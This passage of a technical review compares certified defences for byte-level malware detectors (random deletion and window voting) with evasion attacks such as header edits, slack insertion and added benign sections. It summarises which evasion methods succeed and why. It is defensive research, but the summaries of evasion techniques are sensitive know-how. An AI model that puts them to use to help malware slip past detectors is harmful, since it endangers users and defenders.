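| 512-byte windows | 49,664 bytes | 149,504 bytes | 499,712 bytes |

For the longest file, 24 windows certify almost as much as 512-byte windows do. DRSM certifies nothing for the shortest file, even though every window is classified correctly.

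The datasets also differ, since PACE is newer than BODMAS and includes files larger than 1 MB, which DRSM truncates at 2 MB. Nobody has run both methods on the same files and budgets to separate these effects, so the results don't show that short windows are better by 46 points.

Neither set of figures can be compared directly with an edit-distance radius. At a deletion rate of 99.5%, Huang and colleagues report 91% certified accuracy for RS-Del at a radius of 128 bytes. Gibert and colleagues call this insufficient because attacks usually change thousands of bytes. But those 128 edits can be anywhere in the file and include insertions, while the window certificates cover one contiguous run.

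If an attacker only substitutes bytes, a window vote also certifies a number of scattered edits. Each altered byte affects at most one window, so the verdict is safe against as many substitutions as half the vote margin. A 500,000-byte file has 977 windows of 512 bytes. If 90% of them vote malicious, the margin is 781 and the verdict is safe against any 390 substitutions, compared with the 101 edits that RS-Del certifies at a confidence of 0.9 and a deletion rate of 99.5%. A unanimous vote of DRSM's 24 windows is safe against only 12 substitutions. However, these counts don't cover insertions, so they are not radii in edit distance.

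### False alarms

Both papers report accuracy over benign and malicious files together, so the figures don't show how often the detector flags legitimate software. The evaluation script for DRSM outputs false positives and a confusion matrix, but the paper doesn't report them. Gibert and colleagues give no false-positive rate either.

Their figures allow a rough estimate of the false-alarm rate. They report a "ROC AUC" that nearly equals the accuracy in every row, which suggests they calculated it from final verdicts instead of scores. If so, it is the average of the detection rate on malware and the share of benign files classified correctly. For MalConv with 512-byte windows, this average is 96.06%. The detector caught 96.80% of a separate sample of 500 malicious test files. If that sample is representative, about 4.7% of benign files raised a false alarm. The same calculation for undefended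 MalConv gives about 0.4%. Each estimate could be off by about two points, but the window vote probably raises several times as many false alarms as undefended MalConv, even though overall accuracy is almost the same.

*EXE-Bench* (Ponte, Gibert and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 30 Windows malware detectors, sets ordinary detectors to a false-positive rate of 1%. It leaves certifiable detectors at a simple majority vote because changing their output might interfere with the certificate.

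In principle, a developer could adjust the threshold and still have a valid certificate. Suppose the detector calls a file malicious only if at least a share $\tau$ of its windows vote malicious. After an overwriting attack, the verdict is still safe if

$$n_m(x)-\Delta\;\ge\;\tau N.$$

With 20 windows and $\tau=0.7$, a file with unanimous votes tolerates Δ = 6 instead of 10. For DRSM, this would shorten the longest certified run from about 920 KB to 510 KB. The proof holds for any base classifier, so the developer could also raise the score at which the classifier labels a single window malicious, as Huang and colleagues did for RS-Del. Either change would reduce false alarms but lower certified accuracy on malware. The published results don't show how far that accuracy would fall at a false-positive rate of 1% or less.

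### Newer files

Saha and colleagues give an example of a detector failing on newer software. A MalConv trained on EMBER and VTFeed reached 98.91% accuracy on VTFeed but misclassified 12.22% of PACE's benign programs as malicious. They suggest this happened because companies had updated their software for newer versions of Windows. The change of source may also have contributed, since PACE's benign files come mainly from download sites.

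DRSM's reported accuracy does not include this effect, because its training data contain PACE files from the same month as the test files. A second version of PACE, with 18,500 files from September 2023, could serve as a later test set, but the README gives no results for it.

The BODMAS experiment tests on newer files than it trains on, but the whole collection spans only about 14 months. Both detectors were more accurate on the test files than on the older validation files. AvastConv with 512-byte windows scored 86.89% on the validation files and 96.24% on the test files, and MalConv scored 94.36% and 96.06%. The newest files were apparently easier to classify, so a single split by date is weak evidence of how quickly a detector loses accuracy on newer files.

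In *EXE-Bench*, which covers a longer period, Ponte and colleagues train all detectors on the same data and test them on files collected five years later, in four-month periods. They find that most deep networks perform well only right after deployment. The benchmark measures detection, resistance to attacks and speed, but not certified accuracy, so it does not show whether window votes on newer malware still have the margins that certificates need.

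## What does it cost to certify a long executable?

Window ablation runs the base classifier once per window. The windows don't overlap, so a file of $L$ bytes takes $\lceil L/w\rceil$ calls, and the network reads each byte once. RS-Del makes $n$ calls on remainders of about $(1-p_{\text{del}})L$ bytes each, so the network reads roughly

$$n\,(1-p_{\text{del}})\,L$$

bytes. With the usual 5,000 remainders and a deletion rate of 99.5%, that is 25 times the length of the file. The table gives the counts for a file of 2,000,000 bytes.

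| Method | Calls | Bytes per call | Total, in file lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended MalConv | 1 | 2,000,000 | 1 |
| 20 windows | 20 | 100,000 | 1 |
| 512-byte windows | 3,907 | 512 | 1 |
| RS-Del at 99.9% | 5,000 | 2,000 | 5 |
| RS-Del at 99.5% | 5,000 | 10,000 | 25 |
| RS-Del at 99% | 5,000 | 20,000 | 50 |
| RS-Del at 90% | 5,000 | 200,000 | 500 |

A higher deletion rate therefore reduces the input the network must process and raises the maximum radius, but it lowers accuracy. Huang and colleagues still draw 5,000 samples per text in *AdaptDel*. If a detector used their length-dependent rule to keep 500 bytes of every executable, the network would process 2.5 million bytes per file, regardless of the file's length.

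### Drawing the deletions

These counts leave out producing the remainders, which in the existing implementation takes far longer than running the network. Huang and colleagues timed 1,000 remainders of a 1 MB file on a desktop computer. At a deletion rate of 99%, the processor spent 8.79 seconds deleting bytes, and the graphics card took 0.043 seconds to classify the results. At 90%, the figures were 10.42 and 0.070 seconds. The higher rate leaves a tenth as many bytes, but deletion took only slightly less time. This fits a procedure that makes one random choice per byte of the file for each remainder, or about a billion choices in this test.

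Most of this work looks avoidable. A program can draw the distance from one surviving byte to the next instead of deciding whether to delete each byte. Drawing this distance from a geometric distribution produces exactly the same probabilities as deciding on each byte separately. At a deletion rate of 99.5%, the distance averages 200 bytes, so generating one shortened copy of a 1,000,000-byte file takes about 5,000 random draws instead of 1,000,000. Huang and colleagues suggest running the deletions in parallel or on the graphics card, which would shorten the wait without reducing the number of draws.

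The slow deletions also show up in the time it took to certify whole test sets. Certifying the 13,904 test files in Sleipnir2, a collection of Windows programs from public sources, took 65 hours at a deletion rate of 95%, or 17 seconds per file. Undefended MalConv classified them all in five minutes. Certification took 780 times as long, although the network processed only about 250 times as many bytes. On VTFeed, 27,832 test files took 500 hours at a rate of 97%, or 65 seconds each, against four minutes in total for the undefended model. Files in VTFeed are longer (the certified radii as a share of file size imply a median near 500,000 bytes, against 250,000 in Sleipnir2), and the two experiments ran on different hardware.

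Deleting whole instructions instead of bytes raised the time on Sleipnir2 to 140 hours. Randomized ablation, which masks bytes and so keeps the file at full length, took 210 hours.

Training requires much less extra computation. On Sleipnir2, the undefended model took 22 hours for 50 passes over the training data and RS-Del took 39 hours for 100, so each pass was slightly faster with deletion. But RS-Del needed about 50 passes to converge, while the undefended model needed only 15. On VTFeed, 100 passes took 152 hours with deletion and 139 without.

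### Time per file

Gibert and colleagues timed both families of defence on one machine with an Intel Core i7-7700K processor and a GTX 1080 Ti graphics card. All their files are 1 MB or smaller. The table gives seconds per file with MalConv as the base classifier.

| Detector | Processor | Graphics card |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.013 | 0.021 |
| 512-byte windows | 0.054 | 0.024 |
| Random deletion, 20 remainders | 0.274 | 0.028 |
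| Random deletion, 100 remainders | 1.424 | 0.147 |

Random deletion removes only 3% of the file's bytes here, so 20 shortened copies contain 19.4 times as many bytes as the original, and 100 copies contain 97 times as many. On the processor, classifying them took 21 and 108 times as long as running the undefended model, which is close to what the byte counts predict.

The window vote took four times as long as undefended MalConv even though it reads the same number of bytes. With the other two base classifiers, which used longer windows, the factor was 10 to 12. The paper doesn't explain the difference, but fixed overhead for each window is a likely cause. On the graphics card, which can process many windows at once, the window vote added only 13% to MalConv's time.

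Gibert and colleagues conclude that their randomized detectors are too slow for real-time use. The processor times support this for a deletion rate of 3%, but that rate certifies nothing. At a useful rate of 99.5%, 200 remainders contain as many bytes in total as the original file, so the network would process no more bytes than in a window vote. The speed would then depend mainly on how efficiently the detector draws its deletions. On the graphics card, even the 3% version with 20 remainders was only 14% slower than the window vote.

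### How many votes a certificate needs

Gibert and colleagues reduced the number of remainders from 100 to 20 because the extra votes barely improved detection. For MalConv with random deletion, the ROC AUC (a measure of how well a detector separates malware from benign files) was 98.28% with 100 votes and 98.17% with 20.

A small sample is enough when the base classifier's votes on a file mostly agree. If each vote has a 0.9 probability of being correct, the chance that the correct label gets fewer than 10 of 20 votes is below one in a million. The risk is larger for borderline files. At a probability of 0.6, the correct label gets fewer than half the votes about 13% of the time with 20 votes and 1.7% with 100.

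A certificate needs more than the right winner, because its radius depends on the lower confidence bound $\underline{\mu}$, and a small sample pushes this bound down. Huang and colleagues compute it with the Clopper–Pearson method in *AdaptDel*. This method looks for the lowest confidence at which a result as one-sided as the observed one would still have a 5% chance of occurring. For a unanimous vote of $n$, that chance is $\mu^n$, so the bound has a simple form:

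$$\underline{\mu}^{\,n}=\alpha,\qquad \underline{\mu}=\alpha^{1/n}.$$

The next table gives the bound for unanimous votes and for votes with 90% agreement, along with the certified radius at a deletion rate of 99.5% and a simple majority.

| Votes | Unanimous: bound | Unanimous: radius | 90% agreement: bound | 90% agreement: radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.861 | 89 bytes | 0.717 | 48 bytes |
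| 100 | 0.970 | 126 bytes | 0.836 | 81 bytes |
| 1,000 | 0.997 | 137 bytes | 0.883 | 96 bytes |
| 4,000 | 0.999 | 137 bytes | 0.892 | 99 bytes |

Using 20 votes reduces the radius by about a third for a unanimous file and by about half for a file with 90% agreement. RS-Del also abstains more often, because the bound exceeds one half only if the winner has at least 15 of the 20 votes. With 100 votes the winner needs 59, and with 4,000 it needs 2,053, barely more than half.

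For many files, 4,000 votes are more than the certificate requires. At a deletion rate of 99.5%, Huang and colleagues report a median radius of 137 bytes on Sleipnir2, one byte below the maximum. A radius of 137 allows at most six dissenting votes in 4,000, so at least half the test files had six or fewer. One hundred votes would have certified most of these files at 126 bytes. The paper's main result, the certified accuracy of 91%, is for a radius of 128 bytes, which requires only 112 votes if they are unanimous.

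A certifier could start with a small sample and draw more votes only for files that need them. But it can't just stop the first time the bound passes, because each extra check is another chance for a lucky sample to pass. The usual remedy is to divide the permitted error probability among the checks. For example, two checks at 2.5% each keep the total within 5%.

### Memory and the 2 MB limit

MalConv's input length is limited because training stores 128 GB of filter responses for a batch of 256 files. This memory use is proportional to file length, so both families of defence avoid most of it by shortening the input. Scaling the 128 GB by length gives about 33 MB for a batch of 256 windows of 512 bytes, and about 640 MB for what remains of 256 files of 2,000,000 bytes at a deletion rate of 99.5%.

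Gibert and colleagues say that training on windows takes minimal resources, whereas the original MalConv needed all eight graphics cards of a server that most research groups couldn't afford. DRSM's memory use grows with the number of windows because its training script fits a separate network for each window position. One MalConv has about a million weights, so 24 windows require about 24 million.

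The constant-memory method that Raff and colleagues published in 2021 works for MalConv on full-length files. Only the stretches that produced the 128 pooled maxima affect the weight updates during training, so the program can scan the file piece by piece, record where each maximum occurred and discard everything else. It then needs stored values for at most 128 stretches, whatever the file's length. Gibert and colleagues use this method in their own MalConv and credit it with reducing both running time and memory use.

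Scanning needs even less memory than training because it only has to keep a running maximum for each filter. A window vote only has to keep a running count for each label. Neither requires a 2 MB limit, although a network trained on shorter files might classify longer ones less accurately. Gibert and colleagues excluded files above 1 MB mainly to speed up their experiments, which included attacks that query the detector many times.

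Without a limit, the time still grows with file size. If it grows in proportion, a vote over 512-byte windows would take at least five seconds for a 100 MB program on their processor. An attacker can easily make files this large, so a busy scanning service has a reason to keep some limit even when it has enough memory to do without one.

### What truncation does to the guarantees

If a detector reads only the first 2 MB of a file, inserted bytes can count twice toward the edit distance that a certificate must cover. Suppose an attacker inserts 100 bytes near the start of a 3,000,000-byte program. The insertion pushes the last 100 bytes that the detector would have read past the limit. The detector's input has gained 100 bytes and lost another 100, so the edit distance may be 200 instead of 100.

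For RS-Del, the effect of truncation depends on whether the detector deletes bytes before or after it truncates the file. Huang and colleagues say they truncate all inputs to 2 MB and list the limit among MalConv's settings, but they don't specify the order.

If deletion comes before truncation, the truncation applies to the bytes left after each deletion and can count as part of the base classifier. The proof holds for any base classifier, so every certificate remains valid for the whole file. The 2 MB limit also hardly matters in practice, because at a deletion rate of 99.5% the remaining bytes reach 2 MB only when the original file is about 420 MB long.

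If truncation comes first, one might expect the certified radius to halve, since the edit distance can double. It does not, because the bound in Theorem 5 depends on only two quantities: the change in length and the number of original bytes outside the longest common subsequence. In the example, the part that the detector reads has the same length as before and lacks 100 of its original bytes. The bound is

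$$\mu-1+p_{\text{del}}^{\,100},$$

exactly as for 100 substitutions.

The paper doesn't work through this case, but the argument extends to any mixture of edits. Suppose that $i$ insertions, $d$ deletions and $s$ substitutions fall within the first 2 MB of a longer file. The deletions and substitutions remove $d+s$ original bytes. If there are more insertions than deletions, they push out up to $i-d$ more. The number of missing bytes is therefore at most

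$$s+\max(i,d)\;\le\;r,$$

so the general Levenshtein radius stays the same. The same bound also covers a shorter file that grows past the limit.

Truncation eliminates the larger certified radii for attackers limited to fewer types of edit. At a confidence of 0.9 and a deletion rate of 99.5%, the radius without truncation is 117 for an attacker who only inserts bytes and 321 for one who only deletes them. With truncation, only a radius of 101 can be proved in either case, because insertions also push original bytes past the limit, and deletions bring in bytes from beyond it that the detector had not read before.

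For window ablation, truncation doesn't weaken the certificate against overwritten bytes, because overwriting doesn't move anything, but it makes insertions more damaging. Suppose a detector with section padding reads at most 2,000 windows, and an attacker adds a section that fills 40 windows to a program that already reaches the limit, pushing 40 old windows past it. If the old windows all voted malicious and the new ones vote benign, the margin falls by 80 instead of 40, before counting any changes to the headers. An insertion can then reduce the margin by as much as overwriting the same number of windows, so the weaker requirement that Gibert and colleagues use for insertions no longer suffices. Their published results avoid the problem because no test file exceeds 1 MB, but a deployed detector would have to read the whole file or require the larger margin.

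### Scanning at scale

A scanning service has to repeat the vote for every file it receives. Based on the processor times that Gibert and colleagues measured, one machine could check about 6.5 million files a day with undefended MalConv, 1.6 million with 512-byte windows, 320,000 with 20 remainders and 61,000 with 100. RS-Del's published implementation takes nearly nine seconds for 1,000 remainders of a 1 MB file, so it could check fewer than 10,000 files of that size a day.

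Certification adds almost no computation to a window vote, because the same votes determine both the verdict and the margin. For RS-Del, certification accounts for 4,000 of the 5,000 calls to the base classifier. A developer can measure the detector's robustness by making these calls offline on a test set, and needs to repeat them only after retraining the base classifier.

Leaving them out of the live scanner also removes the check that makes RS-Del abstain when the vote is too close. The scanner could keep this check with less computation by drawing the larger sample only when the first vote is close. Since the larger sample is independent of the first, choosing files this way doesn't bias the confidence bound.

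## Do the certified budgets cover the changes that evasion attacks make?

Some published attacks overwrite a few dozen bytes in a program's headers, while others add several times the program's length. RS-Del's certificates can cover the header edits but are far too small to cover the larger changes. A vote over short windows can certify thousands of added or overwritten bytes in one place, but not a payload as long as the file. Edits scattered through the code can also use up the vote's margin quickly.

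### How much the attacks change

Huang and colleagues measured five attacks on 500 malicious files from Sleipnir2. The table lists the median edit distance between the original and the altered file, alongside the two kinds of budget.

| What the attack changes | Median edit distance | RS-Del radius of 137 bytes | Vote over 512-byte windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Header fields that don't affect behaviour | 17 bytes | large enough | a few windows altered |
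| Unused bytes in the DOS header | 58 bytes | large enough | one window altered |
| Instructions, moved to a new section | 17.2 KB | too small | many windows altered, some added |
| Slack between sections, and the overlay | 34.7 KB | too small | windows altered in several places |
| New sections with content from benign programs | 2.10 MB | too small | about 4,100 windows added |

Raising the deletion rate can't close the gap between the certified budgets and the changes that attacks make. To certify 10,000 edits, RS-Del would need a deletion rate of at least 99.993%, which would leave about 17 bytes of a 250,000-byte program.

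The same program has 489 windows of 512 bytes. Appending 10,000 bytes adds at most 20 windows and alters one, so a margin of 22 votes is always enough. The program has this margin when at least 256 of its 489 windows, or 52%, vote malicious. The 2.10 MB of added sections is about eight times the length of a typical Sleipnir2 file, and no window certificate covers a payload that fills more windows than the original file.

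For moved instructions, the location of the altered bytes matters more than their number. Suppose an attack replaces 50 short pieces of code, totaling 2,500 bytes, in 50 different windows. If all 50 windows switch their votes from malicious to benign, the margin falls by 100. The program therefore needs at least 295 malicious votes out of 489, before counting the new section and the header edits. With DRSM's long windows, the same 50 edits could reach every window that contains code.

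### Which attacker is realistic?

Huang and colleagues defend the edit-distance budget as a measure of the attacker's effort. Many attacks work in steps, each making a small local edit, so the edit distance grows roughly with the number of steps. As further evidence, they tested YARA, a tool that security companies use to match files against signatures. They ran a Nextron Systems rule set on a sample of VTFeed files and found that 83% of the matches depended on fewer than 128 bytes. They conclude that an attacker could evade most rules with fewer than 128 edits.

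The conclusion holds for each rule separately, since changing the matched bytes breaks the match. But one file can match several rules, and the attacker would have to break them all. The figure also describes signatures, and MalConv instead combines 128 filter responses from all over the file, so the figure can't be used to estimate how many edits a neural network can withstand. The highest deletion rate that Huang and colleagues tested on VTFeed was 99%, which caps the radius at 68 bytes. On the collection used to compute the YARA figure, RS-Del certified no file at 128 bytes.

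Gibert and colleagues reply that the strongest attacks usually change thousands of bytes. The measured sizes support this for every attack in the table except the two on headers. In an earlier paper, Gibert and colleagues also explain that attackers have little need to keep their changes small, because altered malware only has to keep working and, unlike an altered image, doesn't have to look like the original. Researchers often limit the size of the change, but mainly by convention. Adding a benign section of 100,000 bytes may take no more steps than adding one of 1,000.

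However, Gibert and colleagues write in the same reply that payloads of a few hundred bytes are enough to get past undefended and randomly smoothed detectors. RS-Del can cover changes of that size if its voting threshold is set to favour malicious verdicts. When 5% of the votes are enough to label a file malicious, the median certified radius on Sleipnir2 is 578 bytes for malware, but the median for benign files drops to 10 bytes.

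Whether small edits succeed also depends on what the attacker knows. A black-box attacker sees only the detector's outputs, while a white-box attacker can also inspect the network and compute gradients, which indicate how changes to the input would move the score. In Huang and colleagues' black-box tests, the two header attacks evaded undefended MalConv on at most 1% of files. In white-box tests by Saha and colleagues, overwriting the DOS header succeeded on 49.5% of files and changing header fields on 26.5%. RS-Del's certificates therefore cover some effective attacks, but in these tests those attacks were effective only with white-box access.

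The contiguous budget has a problem with realism too, since it doesn't fully cover most of the nine attacks that Saha and colleagues test. They count four as fully within their threat model, three as partly within it and two as outside it. But the certificate doesn't cover one of those four, the lengthened DOS header.

Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Certified Malware Detection*, consider an attacker whom neither budget describes well. A metamorphic engine rewrites a program's machine code throughout while preserving what the program does, so it can change a very large number of bytes, anywhere in the program. Their detector uses 2,381 measured features, such as byte counts and imported libraries, instead of raw bytes. It sorts the features into groups of about 50, classifies 50 copies of the feature list, each with a fifth of the groups removed and some noise added, and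 takes a vote.

Giri and colleagues' certificate limits how far a program's features may change, not how many of its bytes. One still has to show how far rewriting a program can move those features. They compare the smoothed detector with their own unsmoothed classifier, so their experiments don't rank it against RS-Del or the window votes.

### Attacks on random deletion

Huang and colleagues attacked MalConv with and without random deletion, on 500 malicious files from Sleipnir2 and 100 from VTFeed. They used six attacks, counting the white-box and black-box versions of the attack that moves instructions separately. They set no limit on the number of edits, allowed up to 200 rounds of optimisation and repeated each attack five times per file. They counted an attack as successful if at least one repeat changed the verdict from malicious to benign. The table gives the success rates, where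 lower is better for the defender.

| Attack | Sleipnir2: MalConv | Sleipnir2: RS-Del | VTFeed: MalConv | VTFeed: RS-Del |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moved instructions, white-box | 73.8% | 56.7% | 94.1% | 74.5% |
| Slack and overlay, white-box | 57.9% | 85.3% | 96.0% | 43.9% |
| DOS header, black-box | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Header fields, black-box | 0.6% | 0% | 1.0% | 0% |
| Moved instructions, black-box | 0.8% | 0% | 10.9% | 0% |
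| Added benign sections, black-box | 99.2% | 54.1% | 76.2% | 100% |

Huang and colleagues report that RS-Del has the lowest attack success rate for four of the six attacks. This holds on both collections, but the four include a tie at zero and two attacks that rarely worked on the undefended network. The one substantial improvement is against the white-box attack that moves instructions, whose success rate falls by 17 percentage points on Sleipnir2 and 20 on VTFeed. Huang and colleagues describe this attack as having no known defence, and it still succeeds against RS-Del on more than half the files.

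These experiments provide little evidence about the certificates. Huang and colleagues ran them at a deletion rate of 97%, which caps the radius at 22 bytes. Only the header-field attack has a median size small enough for a certificate to cover at that rate. A rate of 99.5% allows a radius of 137 bytes, which would cover the 58-byte change to the DOS header, but they report no attacks on a detector with that rate. Four of the six attacks make changes far larger than any radius RS-Del can certify at either rate.

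The direct attack's 54.1% success rate with added sections on Sleipnir2 understates RS-Del's weakness. When Huang and colleagues gave RS-Del files they had altered to evade undefended MalConv, 99.6% passed as benign. An attacker who can query RS-Del directly could also use those files, so the direct attack should succeed at least as often. The gap suggests that the attack's search did not find the best available change, and 99.6% is the better estimate of RS-Del's weakness to added sections.

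Files altered by the other attacks to evade MalConv rarely evaded RS-Del. Moving instructions evaded MalConv on 73.8% of Sleipnir2 files but RS-Del on only 0.4%, and changes to slack and overlay evaded RS-Del on 2.9%. An attacker who optimises individual bytes apparently needs access to the smoothed detector to evade it, whereas adding large amounts of benign content works against both detectors. Huang and colleagues suggest that such content overwhelms the evidence of malice, much as padding a spam email with ordinary words can get it past a filter.

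Random deletion raised the slack attack's success rate on Sleipnir2 from 57.9% to 85.3%. Part of the increase may be because saturated scores had made the attack fail on MalConv. Saha and colleagues noticed that their gradient attack made no progress on files that MalConv scored at exactly 1.0. A saturated score leaves almost no gradient to follow, even if a suitable change exists. Averaging over many copies of a file can produce less extreme scores and restore the gradient. Huang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

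### Attacks on DRSM

Saha and colleagues sampled 200 malicious files that each detector had classified correctly and tried nine attacks on them. They limited appended bytes and slack changes to 10 KB each, and limited the moved instructions to 1% of the file's size. The next table gives the success rates of the attacks, all of which are white-box except the last.

| Attack | MalConv | 4 windows | 8 windows | 12 windows | 24 windows |
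|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appended bytes | 82.5% | 10% | 7% | 1% | 1% |
| Slack between sections | 79.5% | 22.5% | 25.5% | 1% | 1% |
| Lengthened DOS header | 98% | 72% | 78% | 12.5% | 1% |
| DOS header, partly overwritten | 16.5% | 7.5% | 12% | 1% | 1% |
| DOS header, fully overwritten | 49.5% | 41.5% | 41.5% | 5% | 1% |
| Header fields | 26.5% | 10% | 17% | 1% | 1% |
| Moved instructions | 89.5% | 42% | 35.5% | 12.5% | 1% |
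| Instructions replaced in place | 18% | 9.5% | 5% | 2.5% | 1% |
| Added benign sections | 24% | 4% | 1.5% | 1% | 1% |

With four or eight windows, lengthening the DOS header remains a serious threat, which fits the gap in the certificate. But overwriting the DOS header also succeeds on 41.5% of files, although it changes only the first window. Since one changed vote was enough, all these files must have had a margin of zero or one. Many probably had only one voting window, since a file shorter than 256 KB fits into the first of eight windows. Attacking that window is then the same as attacking a single network.

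Saha and colleagues have a different explanation for why header attacks do somewhat better against eight windows than against four. They suggest that the changed header fields may fall into more windows, but this is unlikely because the first window normally holds all the headers in both versions.

The steep drop between eight and 12 windows is harder to explain. When DRSM uses 12 windows, files shorter than 171 KB still have only one window with content, yet overwriting the DOS header succeeds on just 5% of the sampled files. Perhaps few of those files were that short. Alternatively, windows of padding may have counted as malicious votes after all, which would protect short malware from any attack on its first window. The published results don't include file lengths or individual votes, so they can't confirm either explanation.

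With 24 windows, every attack in the table succeeds on exactly 1% of the sample, or two files. Different attacks probably evaded the detector on the same two borderline files. This is far better than the certificates promise. About 40% of the 24-window version's correct verdicts have no certificate against a patch of up to 85 KB. The 10 KB of appended bytes fit the budget but flipped only 1% of the sampled malware. The true weakness lies somewhere in between, since the certificate is pessimistic and the attack may have missed changes that would have worked. (The 40% also includes benign files, so the share for malware may differ.)

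Attacks that move or replace instructions are outside the threat model, so the certificate does not cover them, but they also rarely succeed against 16 or more windows. Saha and colleagues suggest that the changes are spread over several windows, leaving too few in any one window to change its vote. That is plausible when an attack is allowed to change only 1% of the file, but an attacker with a larger budget could put more changes into each window.

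### Attacks on short windows

Gibert and colleagues attacked their detectors on 500 malicious files from BODMAS. All three detectors use MalConv. The table gives the share of files that each detector still caught, and the last column gives the share that the window vote certifies against the change each attack makes.

| Change | Undefended | Random deletion | 512-byte windows | Windows, certified |
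|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.2% | 97.8% | 96.8% | – |
| 10,000 bytes in slack and at the end | 85.0% | 73.8% | 95.8% | 95.4% |
| 4,096 bytes between headers and first section | 35.6% | 77.2% | 96.6% | 96.6% |
| Ten added benign sections | 26.2% | 91.8% | 96.2% | 93.4% |
| Larger gaps between sections | 22.2% | 68.6% | 96.0% | 90.4% |
| Combination of all four types | 33.0% | 66.0% | 85.2% | 81.6% |

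Under the combined attack, the window vote still caught 426 of the 500 files and had certificates for 408 of them. There is no proof that it would catch the other 18 under a different attack. The figure of 408 is approximate because the published rule for insertions can miscount by a few votes, as explained earlier.

The combined attack can be weaker than a single method. Undefended MalConv still detects 33.0% of the files under the combined attack, but only 22.2% under larger gaps alone. Searching over more content at once is harder, and Gibert and colleagues limited every search to 50 steps. An attacker who tried each method separately and kept the best result would do better than the combined attack did.

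The advantage of windows also depends on the base classifier. With MalConvGCT and 2,048-byte windows, the vote catches 83.0% of files under the combined attack, and the same network without a defence catches 81.0%, a difference that could be chance on 500 files. Only 69.6% are certified, which contradicts the paper's claim that certified accuracy exceeds the undefended network's accuracy under attack. Against added sections alone, random deletion does better than windows with this network, at 96.8% to 93.0%. With AvastConv, the window vote catches 79.2% under the combined attack and the undefended network catches 31.2%.

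When Gibert and colleagues shortened MalConvGCT's windows to 512 bytes, the share certified against added sections rose from 84.4% to 92.0%, and the share actually detected rose from 93.0% to 94.6%.

The two studies of added sections report very different results, but they also tested attacks of very different sizes. Huang and colleagues found that nearly all files with such sections could pass RS-Del, and the median change in their study was 2.10 MB. Gibert and colleagues found that random deletion with MalConv still caught 91.8%, but they limited how much content was added, and the high certified share implies that most payloads were much shorter than the original file. They concede that detection drops sharply once the payload reaches the length of the original program, so their window vote does not protect against the larger version of the attack either.

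### The 3% deletion setting

Gibert and colleagues state that their version of RS-Del removes each byte with a probability of 3%, as in the original paper. But the original paper, by Huang and colleagues, uses deletion rates from 90% to 99.9%, and 97% in its attack experiments. A deletion rate of 97% keeps 3% of the bytes, so Gibert and colleagues may have swapped the two numbers, either only in their description or also in their experiments.

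The reported running times match the byte counts for a 3% deletion rate, which suggests that the experiments used that rate. If they had removed 97% of the bytes, 100 shortened copies would together contain only three times as many bytes as the file, and processing them should have been much faster. This isn't proof, because producing the copies also takes time, and slow code could account for part of the difference.

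If the experiments did remove only 3%, they did not test RS-Del as a certified defence, because that rate certifies nothing. The 66.0% in the combined attack would then apply to a detector that reads 20 almost complete copies of the file, and would not be evidence of what a detector with a useful certificate could withstand.

A higher deletion rate would not necessarily help RS-Del. Random deletion removes about the same proportion of the payload as of the rest of the file, so a payload that makes up 10% of the altered file makes up about 10% of each copy, whether the rate is 3% or 97%. The higher rate does break up patterns. At 3%, about 485 of any 500 consecutive payload bytes survive, in order, whereas at 97%, the 500 bytes that a MalConv filter covers come from a stretch of about 16,700 bytes. That should hinder an attack that depends on exact byte sequences more than one that relies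 on large amounts of benign content.

Huang and colleagues provide a partial check because they tested their attacks at a 97% deletion rate. Attacks that changed slack and overlay bytes still succeeded on 85.3% of Sleipnir2 files and 43.9% of VTFeed files, although those changes were larger and guided by gradients. A corrected comparison might therefore narrow the gap between deletion and windows, but it probably wouldn't make deletion safe against payloads of tens of thousands of bytes.

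The window vote also has a higher false-alarm rate, about 4.7% by the same rough calculation that gives 1–2% for random deletion with MalConv. A detector that labels more files malicious is harder to evade, so this may explain some of the window vote's advantage. A fair test would first set both detectors to the same false-alarm rate, as Huang and colleagues did before their attacks.

### Did the attacks aim at the vote?

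An attack designed for a single network can fail against a vote just because it cannot measure its progress. Gradients are the most efficient guide for an attack, but a vote count has no useful gradient because it stays constant until a vote flips. The three groups dealt with this in different ways.

Huang and colleagues adapted their white-box attacks to the whole smoothed detector. They applied the random deletion after MalConv's embedding layer instead of before it, which gives the same result, and averaged the network's scores over the randomly shortened copies of a file instead of counting votes. These changes let the attack follow a gradient through all the copies at once. To save computation, they used 100 copies instead of 1,000, which makes the gradient noisier.

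Saha and colleagues computed gradients through the base classifiers, but they don't describe how they chose which windows to attack when several windows' votes had to change.

Gibert and colleagues used no gradients against any detector. They argue in the earlier paper that gradient attacks can't be applied directly to a majority vote. They used genetic algorithms, which repeatedly vary candidate changes and keep the best ones. The search received a score as well as a verdict, but for a window vote this score appears to be the share of malicious votes. A change that brought a window close to flipping, without changing its vote, would then score no better than a useless one. The other two studies show that gradients were available, through averaged scores or through the base classifier.

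An attack's success against undefended MalConv is a rough measure of its strength. Saha and colleagues used gradients to choose 10 KB of appended bytes and evaded MalConv on 82.5% of files. Gibert and colleagues used a genetic algorithm to choose 10,000 bytes in slack space and at the end of the file, and reduced MalConv's detection rate only from 94.2% to 85.0%. The networks and files differ, but the second attack was probably much weaker, and Gibert and colleagues say it is less effective than the gradient version. The fact that windows also withstand it is therefore weak evidence that they are robust. The attack that uses 4,096 bytes between the headers and the first section is a better test, since it cut undefended MalConv's detection rate to 35.6%.

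Success rates for attacks that add sections vary just as much. These attacks evade undefended MalConv on 24% of files in Saha and colleagues' study, on about 72% of the files it detected before the attack in Gibert and colleagues', and on 76–99% in Huang and colleagues'. Saha and colleagues gave the attack only the detector's final verdict, which may explain much of the difference. The attack's low success rates against DRSM therefore partly reflect its own weakness.

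Attack tests also can't show whether a design is certifiable. In their earlier paper, Gibert and colleagues tested attacks on their overlapping-window design, which has no certificate. The design caught 96.8–97.0% of files when attacks inserted 4,096 bytes behind the headers, and about 95% when they added ten benign sections. Undefended MalConv caught 40.8% and 42.2%, respectively. The overlapping-window design did about as well as the later, certified version, but a better attack could still defeat it.

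For the same reason, the certified 81.6% is stronger evidence for short windows than the observed 85.2%. Apart from the few votes that the published rule may miscount, the certified figure is a minimum for any content the attacker might put in the same places, however good the search. RS-Del offers no such minimum for changes of this size.

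## Can a detector be certified against unlimited added content?

Certificates from both smoothing families stop applying once an attacker adds enough content. With RS-Del, the insertions exceed the certified radius, and with chunk ablation, votes from the new windows outnumber those from the old ones. A defender would like a guarantee that holds however much content is added.

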